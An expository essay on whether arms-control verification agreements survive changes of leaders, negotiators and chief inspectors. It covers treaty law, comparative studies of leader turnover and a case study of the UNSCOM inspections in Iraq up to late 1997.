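# Whether international verification agreements survive turnover of the officials who negotiated them

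## What verification agreements are and what kinds of turnover can affect them

Under a verification agreement, someone checks whether a party keeps a commitment. Governments have made such agreements about nuclear material, missiles and chemical weapons, and since 2023 some have also arranged to test companies' artificial intelligence models. Many of these arrangements are meant to last longer than the people behind them stay in office. Presidents lose elections, negotiators retire, and the heads of inspection bodies finish their terms or lose their posts early. Turnover, the replacement of such a person, may leave the checking unchanged, weaken it or end it. The outcome depends partly on law and partly on how much the arrangement relied on the person who left.

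Some verification hardly depends on officials in the other country. The United States and the Soviet Union used their own satellites and other intelligence to verify their first limits on long-range missiles, agreed in 1972 (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026). US-Soviet arms control did not include on-site inspectors until the INF Treaty of 1987, which abolished ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. By then, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, had been inspecting civilian nuclear plants for decades. Inspectors need visas, access to sites and someone at home who will act on their reports, so a change of officials can disrupt inspections in many more ways than it can disrupt satellite monitoring.

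### The steps of verification

Suppose a country promises to keep its enriched uranium in one storehouse and never to use it in weapons. The country first declares that it has 200 sealed drums, each with a stated weight. Inspectors then visit, count the drums, and open and measure some of them. The chief monitor, who heads the inspecting body, signs a finding on whether the measurements match the declaration. The chief monitor reports to the governing body, which is a council, board or conference of states, and the governing body then makes a decision.

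Every step requires judgement. The country's officials must decide whether to declare a heap of contaminated scrap that contains recoverable uranium. The inspectors must decide whether to check only the storehouse, which tests whether the declaration is correct, or also to look for a second one, which tests whether it is complete. Until 1991 the IAEA concentrated on declared material in declared places, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme.

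Deciding how many drums to open also takes judgement. If someone has emptied 10 of the 200 and the inspectors open 20 at random, they have about a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one empty drum. If they open 60, the chance rises to about 97 per cent. The agreement may fix the number or leave it to the chief monitor, who also has to consider cost and how much disruption the host will accept.

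If one drum weighs two per cent less than its label and the scale can be off by about that much, a chief monitor could honestly respond to the same numbers by recording a measurement error, asking for an explanation or reporting that material may be missing. The governing body has no formula for deciding either. Mayhew and colleagues describe the aim of verification as "sufficient confidence", which they treat as a political rather than technical standard. Verification cannot provide certainty, and how much doubt the parties will tolerate depends on their relations, the past record and how much a violation would harm them.

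Discretion is a chief monitor's freedom to decide what to inspect, what counts as enough evidence and how to report it. UNSCOM, the United Nations commission that inspected Iraq in the 1990s, had a lot of discretion. Inspectors under the US-Russian missile treaties had very little, because they could do only what the inspection protocols explicitly allowed. Those treaties also had no chief monitor or governing body. Each government sent its own inspectors and took its questions to a joint commission, a standing body of representatives from both governments.

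### Three kinds of turnover

When a change of government damages an agreement, the usual reason is that the new leader has different interests. The new leader may have campaigned against the agreement, or may expect less from it than the old one did. In *Building Resilient Negotiations with Democracies*, the negotiation scholar Arvid Bell considers the starkest case, in which an opposition party wins an election just after the talks end and rejects the agreement in every form. Nobody has cheated, and the facts about the weapons haven't changed. Bell suggests that negotiators include a minimum period during which the parties stay bound, and a duty to renegotiate in good faith before anyone withdraws. Such clauses would slow a hostile successor down, but they would do much less to make that successor helpful to inspectors in the meantime.

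When negotiators leave, they take knowledge with them. Negotiators who cannot agree on a point sometimes use constructive ambiguity, which is vague wording that each side can read in its own way. Mayhew and colleagues consider this effective for side issues but risky, because it can cause difficulties later. While the negotiators are still in post, they remember which disputes they agreed to leave alone and can telephone each other, but their successors have only the vague wording. In the storehouse example, the negotiators might have written "reasonable notice" with the shared understanding that it meant two days. A later official could read it as two weeks without thinking that this was cheating.

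International law gives such private understandings limited weight. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the main code of treaty law, an interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. The interpreter can then use the drafting history to confirm that meaning, or to settle it where the words are obscure or lead to an absurd result. But the parties' later practice counts alongside the text if it establishes that they agree on a reading. Ten years of inspections at two days' notice could therefore establish the meaning more firmly than any negotiator's memory. If so, losing the negotiators poses the greatest risk early on, before any practice has built up.

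The skill needed to negotiate such agreements can also be lost. Mayhew and colleagues worry about this because New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arms, has expired without a replacement, and the people who know how to negotiate verification are ageing.

A new chief monitor may apply different standards of evidence. The successor may open 60 drums where the predecessor opened 20, or treat as suspicious a weight discrepancy that the predecessor attributed to scale error. The reports would then differ even though the country's conduct had not changed. A party that trusted the old chief monitor may also suspect the new one of serving whichever government lobbied for the appointment. But turnover can also help, since a host that had stopped speaking to the old chief monitor may let the new one in.

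An agreement's failure is hard to attribute to turnover because many other things happen at the same time. The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of violating it. Mayhew and colleagues attribute much of the collapse to the parties' failure to make full use of their joint commission, and observe that such disputes become harder to settle once they are public. Washington and Moscow had both changed leaders several times since 1987 without ending the treaty, so a change of leader alone does not explain the collapse.

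### A treaty binds the state

By default, a treaty still binds a state after its government changes, because the parties are states, not governments. Article 26 of the United Nations convention requires parties to perform every treaty in force in good faith, and Article 27 bars them from using domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. A new government that inherits an inspection treaty therefore cannot turn inspectors away because its parliament has since banned such visits. The one narrow exception is for consent that obviously broke a domestic rule of fundamental importance about who may conclude treaties. The United States has never ratified the convention, but its courts and executive branch generally accept it as a guide to customary law on many matters, as Mulligan (2023) explains in *International Law and Agreements*, a report for the US Congress.

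The classic example of a state's obligations surviving a change of government is an arbitration between Britain and Costa Rica. In January 1917 Federico Tinoco, Costa Rica's secretary of war, overthrew the president. He governed until August 1919, and the restored government then passed a law annulling his government's contracts with private parties and its high-denomination banknotes. The Royal Bank of Canada held 998,000 colones in those notes, and a British-owned oil company held an exploration concession. Britain took up both claims, and the two governments asked William Howard Taft, the US chief justice, to decide. His award, *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims (Great Britain v. Costa Rica)* (1923), quotes the jurist John Bassett Moore: "though the government changes, the nation remains, with rights and obligations unimpaired". Taft found that Tinoco had been in actual and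 peaceful control of the country. His government could therefore bind the state, even though he had seized power unconstitutionally and Britain had never recognised him.

Britain won that argument but lost most of the case. The bank had known that its money was going to Tinoco and his brother for their own use abroad. The oil concession included tax exemptions that only the full Congress could grant under Tinoco's own constitution, but just one chamber had approved it. Costa Rica had to give the bank only a $100,000 mortgage on the dead brother's estate. A new government therefore inherits an obligation with whatever defects it had at the start. The dispute was also about debts and contracts, and Taft could rule on it only because both governments had agreed to arbitrate. The same rule applies to an inspection treaty whose parties have accepted no judge, but nobody has the power to enforce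 it.

### How easily a successor can leave

A treaty still binds a state after turnover, but the state may leave under the treaty's exit clause or with the consent of all the other parties. If the treaty has no such clause, the convention allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. The state must then give at least twelve months' notice.

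What differs more is how much a successor has to do at home. In international law "treaty" covers any written agreement between states that international law governs, whatever its title. In US usage the word means only an agreement that two-thirds of the Senate has approved. An executive agreement also binds the United States internationally, but the president concludes it without that vote. A political commitment is an agreement between governments that is not binding under international law; the Iran nuclear deal of 2015 was one. Mulligan's account of US practice gives roughly this picture:

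| Form | Binding under international law? | How a later US president can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty with Senate approval | Yes | By giving notice under its terms, in modern practice without asking Congress |
| Executive agreement that Congress authorised | Yes | As the authorising law provides; if the law is silent, lawyers disagree on whether the president can act alone |
| Executive agreement on the president's sole authority | Yes | By the president's own decision, subject to any notice the agreement requires |
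| Political commitment | No | By the president's own decision |
| Memorandum of understanding | Depends on what the parties intended | As for whichever of the other forms it really is |

Senate approval does less than it seems to stop a later president from ending a treaty. In the nineteenth century presidents generally ended treaties with the approval of Congress or the Senate, but in the twentieth they came to act alone. When members of Congress sued to stop President Carter from ending a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed in 1979 without settling who has the power to end treaties. In 2020 Justice Department lawyers advised that Congress could not even require 120 days' notice before the president withdrew from the Open Skies Treaty.

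Luke Schumacher, a doctoral student writing in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Trump's Iran Deal is Built to Fail* (2026), still thinks that treaties last better, because leaving one does a president more political damage. He cites NATO, which President Trump has threatened to leave but has made no effort to leave. But Bell's list of US withdrawals after the 2016 election includes two treaties that the Senate had approved, INF and Open Skies, as well as the Iran deal and the Paris climate agreement. Schumacher may well be right on average, but some of a treaty's durability probably comes from the broad support needed to win two-thirds of the Senate, and would exist even if the agreement took another legal form.

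A notice period for withdrawal can matter as much as an agreement's form if an election falls within it. In 2020 the Trump administration gave the one year's notice that a 1948 law required for the United States to leave the World Health Organization. President Biden took office before the year was up and rescinded the notice, so that time the change of president kept the United States in the organization.

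Memoranda are the hardest agreements to classify, because the title does not determine their legal status. A memorandum between two governments is a treaty in the international sense if they meant international law to govern it; otherwise it may be a political commitment. The Vienna Convention does not cover a memorandum between a government and a company, but such a memorandum may still be enforceable in court. Oyarzabal (2024), a member of the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works on codifying international law, pointed out that agreements of this general kind are non-binding in international law because they are political or because domestic law governs them, not because they are unenforceable. The commission has not finished its work on the subject, and Fife (2026) presented five draft conclusions to it in June.

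An agreement's content can matter more than its formal status. According to Schumacher in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, the memorandum that the United States and Iran signed in June 2026 leaves the question of Iran's highly enriched uranium to later talks. A successor on either side would therefore inherit few definite duties concerning the uranium.

### Four tests of survival

An agreement can be in force and do nothing, so the legal status of the text is a poor measure of survival when taken alone. Four tests give a better one:

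- The text stays in force. For a political commitment, which has no legal force, this means that no party has renounced it.
- Access continues: inspectors still reach the places and data that the agreement promises them.
- The chief monitor still reports findings, including unwelcome ones.
- The parties still accept those findings as a basis for decisions, even when they dislike them.

Suppose the country with the 200 drums made its promise in a treaty with a neighbour. A new president dislikes the treaty but does not want the blame for ending it. She sends no notice of withdrawal, so the text stays in force. Her foreign ministry stops issuing visas to the more experienced inspectors, then closes most of the storehouse indefinitely for repairs. A new chief monitor, anxious to keep the few remaining visits, drops the yearly table of measurements and reports only that work is continuing. The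 neighbour's government decides that the reports are useless and goes back to relying on its spies. The treaty has passed the first test but failed the other three, without anyone announcing a change.

A material breach includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. The neighbour could call the closed storehouse such a breach and suspend or end the treaty under Article 60 of the United Nations convention. It does not have to, and a treaty can stay in force for years because the injured party prefers an ineffective treaty to no treaty.

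Agreements can also be carried out, at least in part, without ever taking legal effect. The United States never ratified SALT II, the 1979 agreement on long-range missiles and bombers, but Mayhew and colleagues record that each side promised to respect its terms as long as the other did. That understanding lasted into the mid-1980s, several years after Ronald Reagan replaced Jimmy Carter. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force either. Much of its network of monitoring stations is still running and sending data to an international centre, though on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty takes effect.

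## What comparative studies find when leaders change

The United States and the Soviet Union kept to SALT II for years after Reagan replaced Carter, but one case cannot show how often commitments outlast the leaders who made them. Political scientists have looked for patterns across many alliances, treaties and international organisations. Nearly all of this work is about national leaders, and very little covers inspections.

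### Alliances, ratifications and arms orders

Democracies replace their leaders often, which might make them unreliable partners. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) used bilateral military alliances between 1919 and 2001 to test whether a change of leader made a country more likely to end an alliance before its scheduled date. They distinguished new leaders who drew their support from the same domestic interests as their predecessors from those who drew it from different ones.

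In non-democracies, alliances were more likely to end early when the leader's source of support changed, as in a palace coup or the fall of a ruling party. In democracies, such a change, for example through an election, had no effect on that probability.

Mattes and Leeds, with Matsumura, later published CHISOLS, a general dataset on leaders' sources of support. Mehrl (2025) explains its coding rule in *Arming the new Sheriff in Town*. In a democracy, the source of support changes when the new leader comes from a different party, so Reagan's succession to Carter counts as a change but George H. W. Bush's succession to Reagan does not. In an autocracy, it changes when one ruling clique or regime replaces another, so succession by a king's son or a fellow junta member does not count. About half of all leader changes involve a new source of support.

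The usual explanation for the difference between regimes is that an elected leader has to win over ministers, and often one or two chambers of parliament, to change policy. That constraint is weaker in the United States, where a president can withdraw from most agreements unilaterally, as President Trump did from the Iran deal. Leeds and Mattes (2022) later extended the argument to foreign policy more widely in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, and again found that democracies were steadier. In *New Rice book*, Rice University's announcement of that work, Leeds said that Brexit and some of Trump's changes may be exceptions. She left open whether political polarisation will alter the pattern.

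Agreements that a leader has signed but not yet ratified look more fragile. *International Treaty Ratification and Leader Turnover* (Böhmelt 2019) examined multilateral treaties since the end of the Cold War. Ratification became less likely after a leader who had plausibly favored it gave way to a successor who relied on different social groups for support.

Inertia is one possible reason for the contrast with democratic alliances. An alliance lasts until somebody ends it, but ratifying a signed treaty takes action. Inspections require continual action, even if only to issue visas and unlock doors. If inertia protects alliances, it would protect the text of a verification agreement much better than inspectors' access.

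Arms sales are a reason not to make too much of this, because each new order also requires both governments to act. Mehrl used orders for major weapons between 1950 and 2022 to test whether countries ordered less from their previous suppliers after their leader changed. Mehrl expected a drop, because a supplier cannot be sure what a new leader will do with the weapons, but found almost none. A change in the leader's source of support lowered the probability of an order by about 1.5 percentage points in the most complete model, and there was no reliable drop in simpler ones. The drop was no larger in autocracies than in other countries. Mehrl suggests that suppliers use arms to gain influence, and so have a reason to keep selling to a new leader. A government that wants to keep its inspectors in a country might likewise work harder to please a new leader there.

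Diplomatic alignment is easier to change. According to Old Dominion University's summary of their work, Bryan Rooney and a co-author found that new leaders change how their countries vote in the United Nations General Assembly, across a wide range of international conditions. A vote requires little of a country and commits it to almost nothing afterwards. Turnover therefore affects some parts of foreign policy more than others, and an average across alliances, votes and arms orders would poorly predict how it affects inspections.

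### Distrust of a person and distrust of a state

A successor can also repair cooperation. In *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, McGillivray and Smith (2000) worked out when this should happen. They start from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two governments each choose to cooperate or cheat. In their example, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. In a single round, each government does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

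If the game repeats and a government responds to any cheating by never cooperating with that country again, cheating gains 1 point today (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 point in every later round (2 instead of 3). Patience, written δ, is the value today of one point in the next round. The later losses are worth δ/(1 − δ) today, which matches or exceeds the gain only if δ is at least 1/2, so less patient governments cheat.

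McGillivray and Smith then change the target of the punishment. The victim refuses to cooperate only while the leader who cheated stays in office, and starts afresh with the successor. This creates two new decisions:

- The citizens can keep the cheating leader and get 2 in every round, or pay a one-off cost K to replace the leader and get 3. Replacement is worth it if K is no more than δ/(1 − δ).
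- The leader, who expects to lose office for cheating, compares 1 extra point today with the value of holding office in all later rounds. If office is worth 10 points a round, the leader cooperates as long as δ is at least 1/11.

A leader can therefore be far less patient than before and still keep a promise. Citizens dismiss a leader who cheats, even if they liked the cheating, because dismissal restores cooperation.

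The fall from 1/2 to 1/11 is less impressive because both conditions must hold at once. When δ is 1/11, citizens will replace a cheating leader only if they lose 0.1 points or less by doing so. At 1/2, they would accept a loss of up to 1 point. Impatient citizens put little value on restoring future cooperation, so their threat to dismiss a leader is credible only when they lose almost nothing by it. Leaders on both sides must also be easy to remove. If either is not, McGillivray and Smith's threshold for δ goes back to 1/2, and relations stay bad until the offending leader dies or loses office.

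Their example is Jordan. The Gulf states cut economic ties after King Hussein refused to enforce sanctions on Iraq, and Jordan went without their aid for eight years. After Hussein died in February 1999, the same states quickly offered money and trade to his son Abdullah, though he had made few if any real policy changes. This fits the model, but the Gulf states may also have feared that the new king would fall without money.

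The model assumes that everyone can see who cheated. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* adds noise to what governments observe and still concludes that leaders who are easy to replace can commit to deeper and more reliable cooperation. Under a verification agreement, the evidence of cheating would come largely from the chief monitor. If one side distrusted the chief monitor, the mechanism would be weaker because citizens would have less reason to believe that their leader had cheated.

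A new leader can also inherit a problem unrelated to personal trust. If ten drums of uranium went missing under the previous government, a neighbouring country may believe that the new president is honest and still want to know where they went. The new president can restore access at once by admitting inspectors, but establishing what happened to the drums may take much longer, particularly if the officials who moved them have gone.

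Changes in a leader's backers may also help end long rivalries between states. *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry* uses the CHISOLS data to study the end of rivalries, arguing that some domestic groups benefit from a rivalry and others do not. Leeds and colleagues found that a new source of support can break up an alliance, and the same kind of change may help enemies reach an agreement.

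### Bargaining before an election and testing after it

Negotiators usually know when the next election is due and can plan for a successor. Buisseret and Bernhardt (2018), in *Re-election and Renegotiation*, model a government that bargains with a foreign one over a project in return for payment. For example, the government might admit inspectors in return for aid. The winner of the next election inherits the terms, and either government can then propose new ones. If the other refuses, the old terms stand, though the winner may abandon the project.

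Suppose first that the deal does not affect the election. The two governments then sign whenever the project is worth more to them jointly than it costs at the time. Their beliefs about who will win do not affect whether they sign or how they divide the gains.

When voters take the deal into account, the incumbent's attitude matters a lot. Voters who already have generous terms prefer a party that will keep those terms. Voters with poor terms may prefer a hostile party, because it can win better terms by threatening more credibly to walk away. So the foreign government has a reason to be generous to a friendly incumbent just before an election. Buisseret and Bernhardt show that the two may even sign a deal that loses value in the short run. A hostile incumbent may refuse a worthwhile deal when an election is close, because good terms would help its more conciliatory opponents.

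They cite some supporting evidence from International Monetary Fund loans, where the fund demanded milder labour reforms in agreements negotiated within six months of an election. But in their model the government either carries out the project or openly abandons it, so there is no secret cheating for inspectors to find. The model is relevant to whether an agreement gets signed and whether a successor renounces it, but hardly relevant to access or reporting.

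In *Same as the Old Boss?*, Wu, Licht and Wolford (2021) describe a danger they call the turnover trap. Foreign rivals may test a new leader because they do not know how much that leader would risk in a confrontation. The new leader wants a reputation for toughness and reacts more aggressively than an experienced leader of the same resolve would. Both sides' actions make war more likely, even though neither wants one.

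Wu, Licht and Wolford studied disputes between strategic rivals from 1918 to 2007. The probability of escalation fell as leaders spent longer in office, but only for two kinds of leader: democratic leaders with no link to their predecessor's coalition, and autocrats who had inherited their predecessor's coalition. Binghamton University's *Turnover test* explains this by what rivals gain from testing a new leader. A democratic leader from a new party is unfamiliar but secure until the next election, so rivals benefit from finding out what the leader is like. An autocrat who took power by force may be busy with enemies at home and may not last, so testing him could be a waste of time. An autocratic heir is more secure and, unlike a democratic heir, is not tied to the predecessor's policies.

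These results are compatible with the finding that democratic turnover does not affect alliances, because allies and rivals have different reasons to react to a new leader. The evidence on rivals may be more relevant to verification, since governments rarely demand inspections of countries they trust. A new leader who wants to look tough could refuse a visit that the previous leader would have allowed, and a rival could demand an unusually intrusive visit to see how the new leader responds. However, Wu, Licht and Wolford measured the escalation of disputes and did not study inspections.

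### Why states leave organisations and why some organisations last

Many inspectors work for international organisations, so a successor who wants to stop inspections might withdraw their country from the organisation. States rarely leave international organisations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, counted 488 exits since 1914 from organisations with at least three member states, a secretariat (a permanent staff) and regular meetings. About four-fifths were withdrawals, or three or four a year worldwide, and the rest were suspensions. The rate of withdrawal has not risen recently. By some calculations, states do not carry out about 90 per cent of their threats to leave.

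The researchers explain withdrawal as a result of bargaining. Countries tend to leave when their preferences have moved away from those of other members, and when their power is declining, because they expect to have even less influence later. A new leader can shift a country's preferences, and the researchers accept that domestic politics drives some exits, but they found no systematic link between withdrawal and populism or nationalism. They also found that countries were no more likely to leave organisations with stronger authority or tougher enforcement. This suggests that giving a body more independence does not generally drive its members out.

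About half of the states that withdraw eventually return. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, under Reagan and returned in 2003 under George W. Bush. It left again in 2018 under Trump, returned in 2023 under Biden, and is due to leave once more on 31 December 2026. Changes of president clearly mattered, but neither George H. W. Bush nor Bill Clinton brought the country back. A twenty-year absence would also do more harm to inspections than to cultural cooperation, because returning inspectors cannot count drums that someone moved ten years earlier.

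Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of international organizations* (2018) found that 218 of the 561 organisations that states founded between 1815 and 2005 had ceased to exist by 2015. Bodies with global membership or several broad functions were more likely to survive. Security organisations ended more often than average, usually during wars and other upheavals, and states tended not to replace them. Technical and scientific organisations ended less often. An inspection body is both a security and a technical organisation, so it is hard to say which rate applies.

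Her data leave out several of the arrangements that matter most for verification. She excludes bilateral bodies, such as the US-Russian joint commissions, and bodies created by other international organisations, such as UNSCOM, which the UN Security Council set up. Some of those were never meant to be permanent.

Staff size seems to matter a great deal. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, followed a sample of 150 organisations from 1815 to 2014, of which 36 died without a successor. Organisations with more than 50 permanent staff were much less likely to die. For the years since 1945, the estimate implies that their risk was about 89 per cent lower at any given age, other things being equal, though the plausible range is roughly 40 to 98 per cent. Only four large organisations in the sample died, including the League of Nations.

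Debre and Dijkstra think large secretariats help members to find compromises, adapt to new problems and resist attacks. When the United States stopped funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, for example, the agency lobbied other governments to pay more. But the causation may run the other way, because states give more staff to organisations they already want to keep. Staff numbers were also missing mostly for organisations that had failed, and the researchers classed an organisation as small if the literature gave no sign of a sizeable staff. Any large but poorly documented organisation that failed would therefore be counted as small, making small organisations look more fragile than they were.

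They found no significant benefit from flexible treaties, meaning those with withdrawal clauses, amendment procedures or loosely worded mandates. Their combined estimate is close to zero but so imprecise that flexibility might cut an organisation's risk of death by more than half or triple it. The result also concerns only the death of whole organisations, so a clause that slows down one hostile successor could still be useful.

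Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, argues that organisations rarely die outright and that many become "zombies", which keep operating without making progress on their mandates. She attributes the difference largely to the quality of the bureaucracy, which depends partly on its freedom to make policy and on whether its location attracts good staff. Her evidence comes from economic organisations. If an inspection body became a zombie, a count of dead organisations would not include it.

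### Surviving a series of successors

Even a small risk at each succession adds up. If each new leader keeps an agreement with probability p, regardless of what earlier leaders did, the chance that it survives n successors is pⁿ. Two countries that each replace their leader every five years will have ten successors between them in 25 years.

| Number of successors | Chance of survival if p = 0.9 | Chance of survival if p = 0.98 |
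|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 59% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 82% |
| 20 | 12% | 67% |

These values of p are only illustrations, and no study has estimated the true figure for verification agreements. The difference between 0.9 and 0.98 would be hard to notice at any one election, but over ten successors an agreement would probably fail at 0.9 and probably last at 0.98.

The assumption of independence is doubtful. Successors differ in predictable ways, since about half inherit their predecessor's source of support and presumably pose less risk. Debre and Dijkstra found that organisations are most likely to fail in their first 20 to 30 years, so the tenth successor may pose less risk than the first. Risks can also coincide, as when a war brings hardliners to power in both countries.

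Agreements also differ in how likely successors are to keep them. Suppose that half are so well established that every successor keeps them, while each successor keeps any one of the other half with probability 0.8. The average chance of surviving the first successor is still 0.9. But after ten successors about 55 per cent of the agreements survive, compared with 35 per cent in the table, because most of the fragile ones have ended and those left are safer. A long record of survival is therefore some evidence that an agreement will survive the next change, though weaker evidence if all the earlier successors came from the same party.

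The table lists each agreement as either kept or lost, and the data on alliances and withdrawals are coded in much the same way. A successor who halves the number of visits would therefore count as having kept the agreement.

### The missing evidence on chief monitors

None of these studies isolates the effect of changing the chief monitor. Leeds and colleagues, Böhmelt and Mehrl track national leaders. Debre and Dijkstra measure how many people a secretariat employs, but not who runs it. Their results make it plausible that a large permanent staff would keep inspections going when the chief monitor changes, but they did not test this.

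A statistical test would be difficult because few international bodies carry out inspections, and each has had only a handful of heads. The test would also have to account for why member states chose each head. If they already wanted tougher or milder reports, the reports may change after the appointment without the new head causing the change.

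## Iraq, 1991–2003: three chief inspectors

The United Nations inspections of Iraq are fairly close to an experiment in replacing the chief monitor. Three men ran them over twelve years: Rolf Ekeus, a Swedish diplomat, from 1991 to mid-1997; Richard Butler, an Australian diplomat, from then until June 1999; and Hans Blix, another Swede, from March 2000. Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq throughout, so a new government cannot explain any of the changes. Inspections stopped about seventeen months after Butler took over, and many people blamed him.

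### The embargo and the chairman's reports

After a US-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) set the terms of a ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and to declare what it had within fifteen days. A special commission, UNSCOM, would inspect the declared sites and any others it chose, while the IAEA dealt with nuclear weapons. In return, under paragraph 22, the ban on buying Iraqi oil would end once the Council had approved a compensation scheme and agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament.

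Iraq had little hope of ending the embargo without a favourable report from UNSCOM's executive chairman, its chief monitor, although paragraph 22 does not mention him. The Council had no inspectors of its own, and the resolution set no standard for judging when Iraq had done enough. According to a Washington Institute forum report, the Council set broad guidelines and let UNSCOM carry them out as it saw fit. This gave the chairman a great deal of discretion. Any of the Council's five permanent members could still veto a decision to act on a favourable report.

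Ekeus told the oral historian Jean Krasno (1998) that he had expected the work to take about six months, because everyone assumed that Iraq would gladly trade whatever weapons had survived the war for the right to sell its oil. He also regarded the resolution as partly a contract, since the ceasefire depended on Iraq's formal acceptance of it. His deputy, Charles Duelfer, later thought the seeds of failure were present from the beginning, because the Council was forcing a defeated Iraq to surrender weapons that it considered vital.

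### Ekeus and the June 1995 report

Duelfer, a US State Department official on loan to UNSCOM, served as deputy chairman from October 1993 until the commission closed. In *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (Sutterlin 2000), he said that Ekeus ran the small staff on a kind of "hub and spoke" system. People went directly to Ekeus instead of through the deputy, and Ekeus stayed involved in everything. This loose structure had drawbacks, since most of the staff worked on missiles and chemical weapons, which Iraq obviously had, and UNSCOM employed no full-time biologist until 1994.

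Ekeus worked hard to keep the Council united, briefing the Gulf states and the non-aligned countries as well as the Council's members. In Baghdad he could threaten to report obstruction to a united Council, or he could point to paragraph 22. He told Iraqi ministers that if he reported that Iraq had complied, the United States would find it very difficult to keep the embargo. He made the same point to officials in Washington, then told the Iraqis how the conversation had gone. Duelfer never knew whether the Iraqis believed him, but they seemed tempted for years.

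By early 1995 UNSCOM had learned that Iraq had bought tonnes of growth medium, a nutrient used to grow bacteria. Hospitals buy it by the kilogram. Iraqi officials said uneducated clerks had ordered too much. That spring Ekeus, UNSCOM's chairman, and Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, reached an understanding that Iraq would satisfy Ekeus on biology if his regular report in June was favourable on missiles and chemical weapons.

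Ekeus kept his side of the bargain. Duelfer and some colleagues objected, and the staff settled on wording vague enough for readers to draw their own conclusions. The Iraqis judged it good enough, and in July they admitted to Ekeus that they had run an offensive biological weapons programme, though they claimed they had never put the agents into weapons and had destroyed everything before the war.

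UNSCOM already had reason to doubt Iraq's account of the other programmes. In February Duelfer and two colleagues had gone to northern Iraq to question Wafiq al-Samarrai, a former head of Iraqi military intelligence, who led them to believe that Iraq was hiding a good deal, particularly about the nerve agent VX. Ekeus was therefore using his discretion over reporting to bargain with Iraq. This got him an admission that four years of inspections had not produced, but the Council received a more favourable account than some of his own experts believed.

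In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, who had directed many of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. The Iraqi government did not know what he would reveal, and hurriedly gave UNSCOM a large collection of documents at a chicken farm he had owned. UNSCOM concluded from the documents and the gaps in them that Iraq had continued some weapons work after 1991, had kept prohibited material and had an organised system for hiding it. Duelfer told Sutterlin that the June report had been a mistake.

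Kamel himself believed that Iraq's weapons had been destroyed, according to an article published by UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the United Nations. The report's main error may therefore have been treating Iraq as nearly honest, rather than overlooking a large arsenal. Either way, Ekeus did not want Iraq to fool him again.

### Intrusive inspections in 1996

In autumn 1995 Ekeus approved a special investigation of how Iraq hid things. Nikita Smidovich led it, and Scott Ritter, a former US marine, did much of the analysis. The inspectors hoped to catch prohibited material on the move. Failing that, Duelfer said, they meant to annoy Iraq so much that it would decide concealment was not worth the trouble.

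The first of these inspections took place in March 1996 and another followed in June. They targeted security organisations, including the Special Republican Guard, that UNSCOM believed had moved prohibited items. Butler later told Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* that the units that moved weapons material were the same ones that protected the president. This made it very hard for Iraq's government to distinguish a search for missiles from a search for Saddam, and it may not have tried to do so.

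In June Iraqi forces kept inspectors out of three sites for long periods. The Council voted 15 to 0 to demand access, and Washington began to gather support for using force if Iraq refused. But the Council first sent Ekeus to Baghdad to obtain immediate and unconditional access. He returned with a signed statement in which Iraq promised this, and with a list of procedures for sites Iraq called sensitive. Only a limited number of inspectors could enter such a site, and they had to wait outside until a senior Iraqi official arrived, which took about an hour and a half around Baghdad.

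Formally, the procedures were Ekeus's instructions to his inspectors, but he had negotiated them with Aziz. Duelfer thought this was the turning point, because it undid the American effort to unite the Council behind force and showed Iraq that the Council's demands had limits. Ekeus thought it was the best deal available. Paul Hatt, a British defence official who sat on UNSCOM's advisory board of commissioners, sided with Ekeus, although the British and US governments had sharply criticised the procedures. Hatt (2001) argued in *Misunderestimated Arms Control* that without firm support at the highest level it was hard to see what else Ekeus could have done, and that limited access was better than none.

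Both men may be right. The procedures got inspectors into places they might not otherwise have seen. But they had also weakened UNSCOM's right under Resolution 687 to go anywhere at any time, already a year before Butler arrived.

### Butler and the end of access

Ekeus left in mid-1997 to become Sweden's ambassador in Washington, and Butler succeeded him. In *Leaving Behind the UNSCOM Legacy in Iraq* (Arms Control Today, 1997), Ekeus said the routine monitoring of known factories and laboratories was working well, but the search for hidden weapons was not finished. The monitoring centre in Baghdad had more than 100 staff, with some 150 cameras in the field. Ekeus believed Iraq was still trying to keep biological agents, VX and missile parts, and said an honest Iraqi government could settle everything in about six months.

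In June 1997 a dispute over access ended with another unanimous resolution. On 23 October a divided Council threatened to restrict Iraqi officials' travel if the obstruction continued. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* (2003) records ten votes in favour and five abstentions, from China, Egypt, France, Kenya and Russia. Iraq then banned American inspectors and refused to accept flights by the U-2, an American spy plane that photographed sites for UNSCOM. Butler withdrew his staff from Iraq, which UNSCOM had never done before.

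The Council united again on 12 November to impose the travel restrictions, and Russia took the lead in ending the crisis. But at an emergency meeting of UNSCOM's commissioners, the Russian member proposed giving each of the five permanent Council members its own deputy chairman, saying this would make the commission more efficient. The other commissioners did not agree. The proposal was plainly a challenge to the American hold on Duelfer's post.

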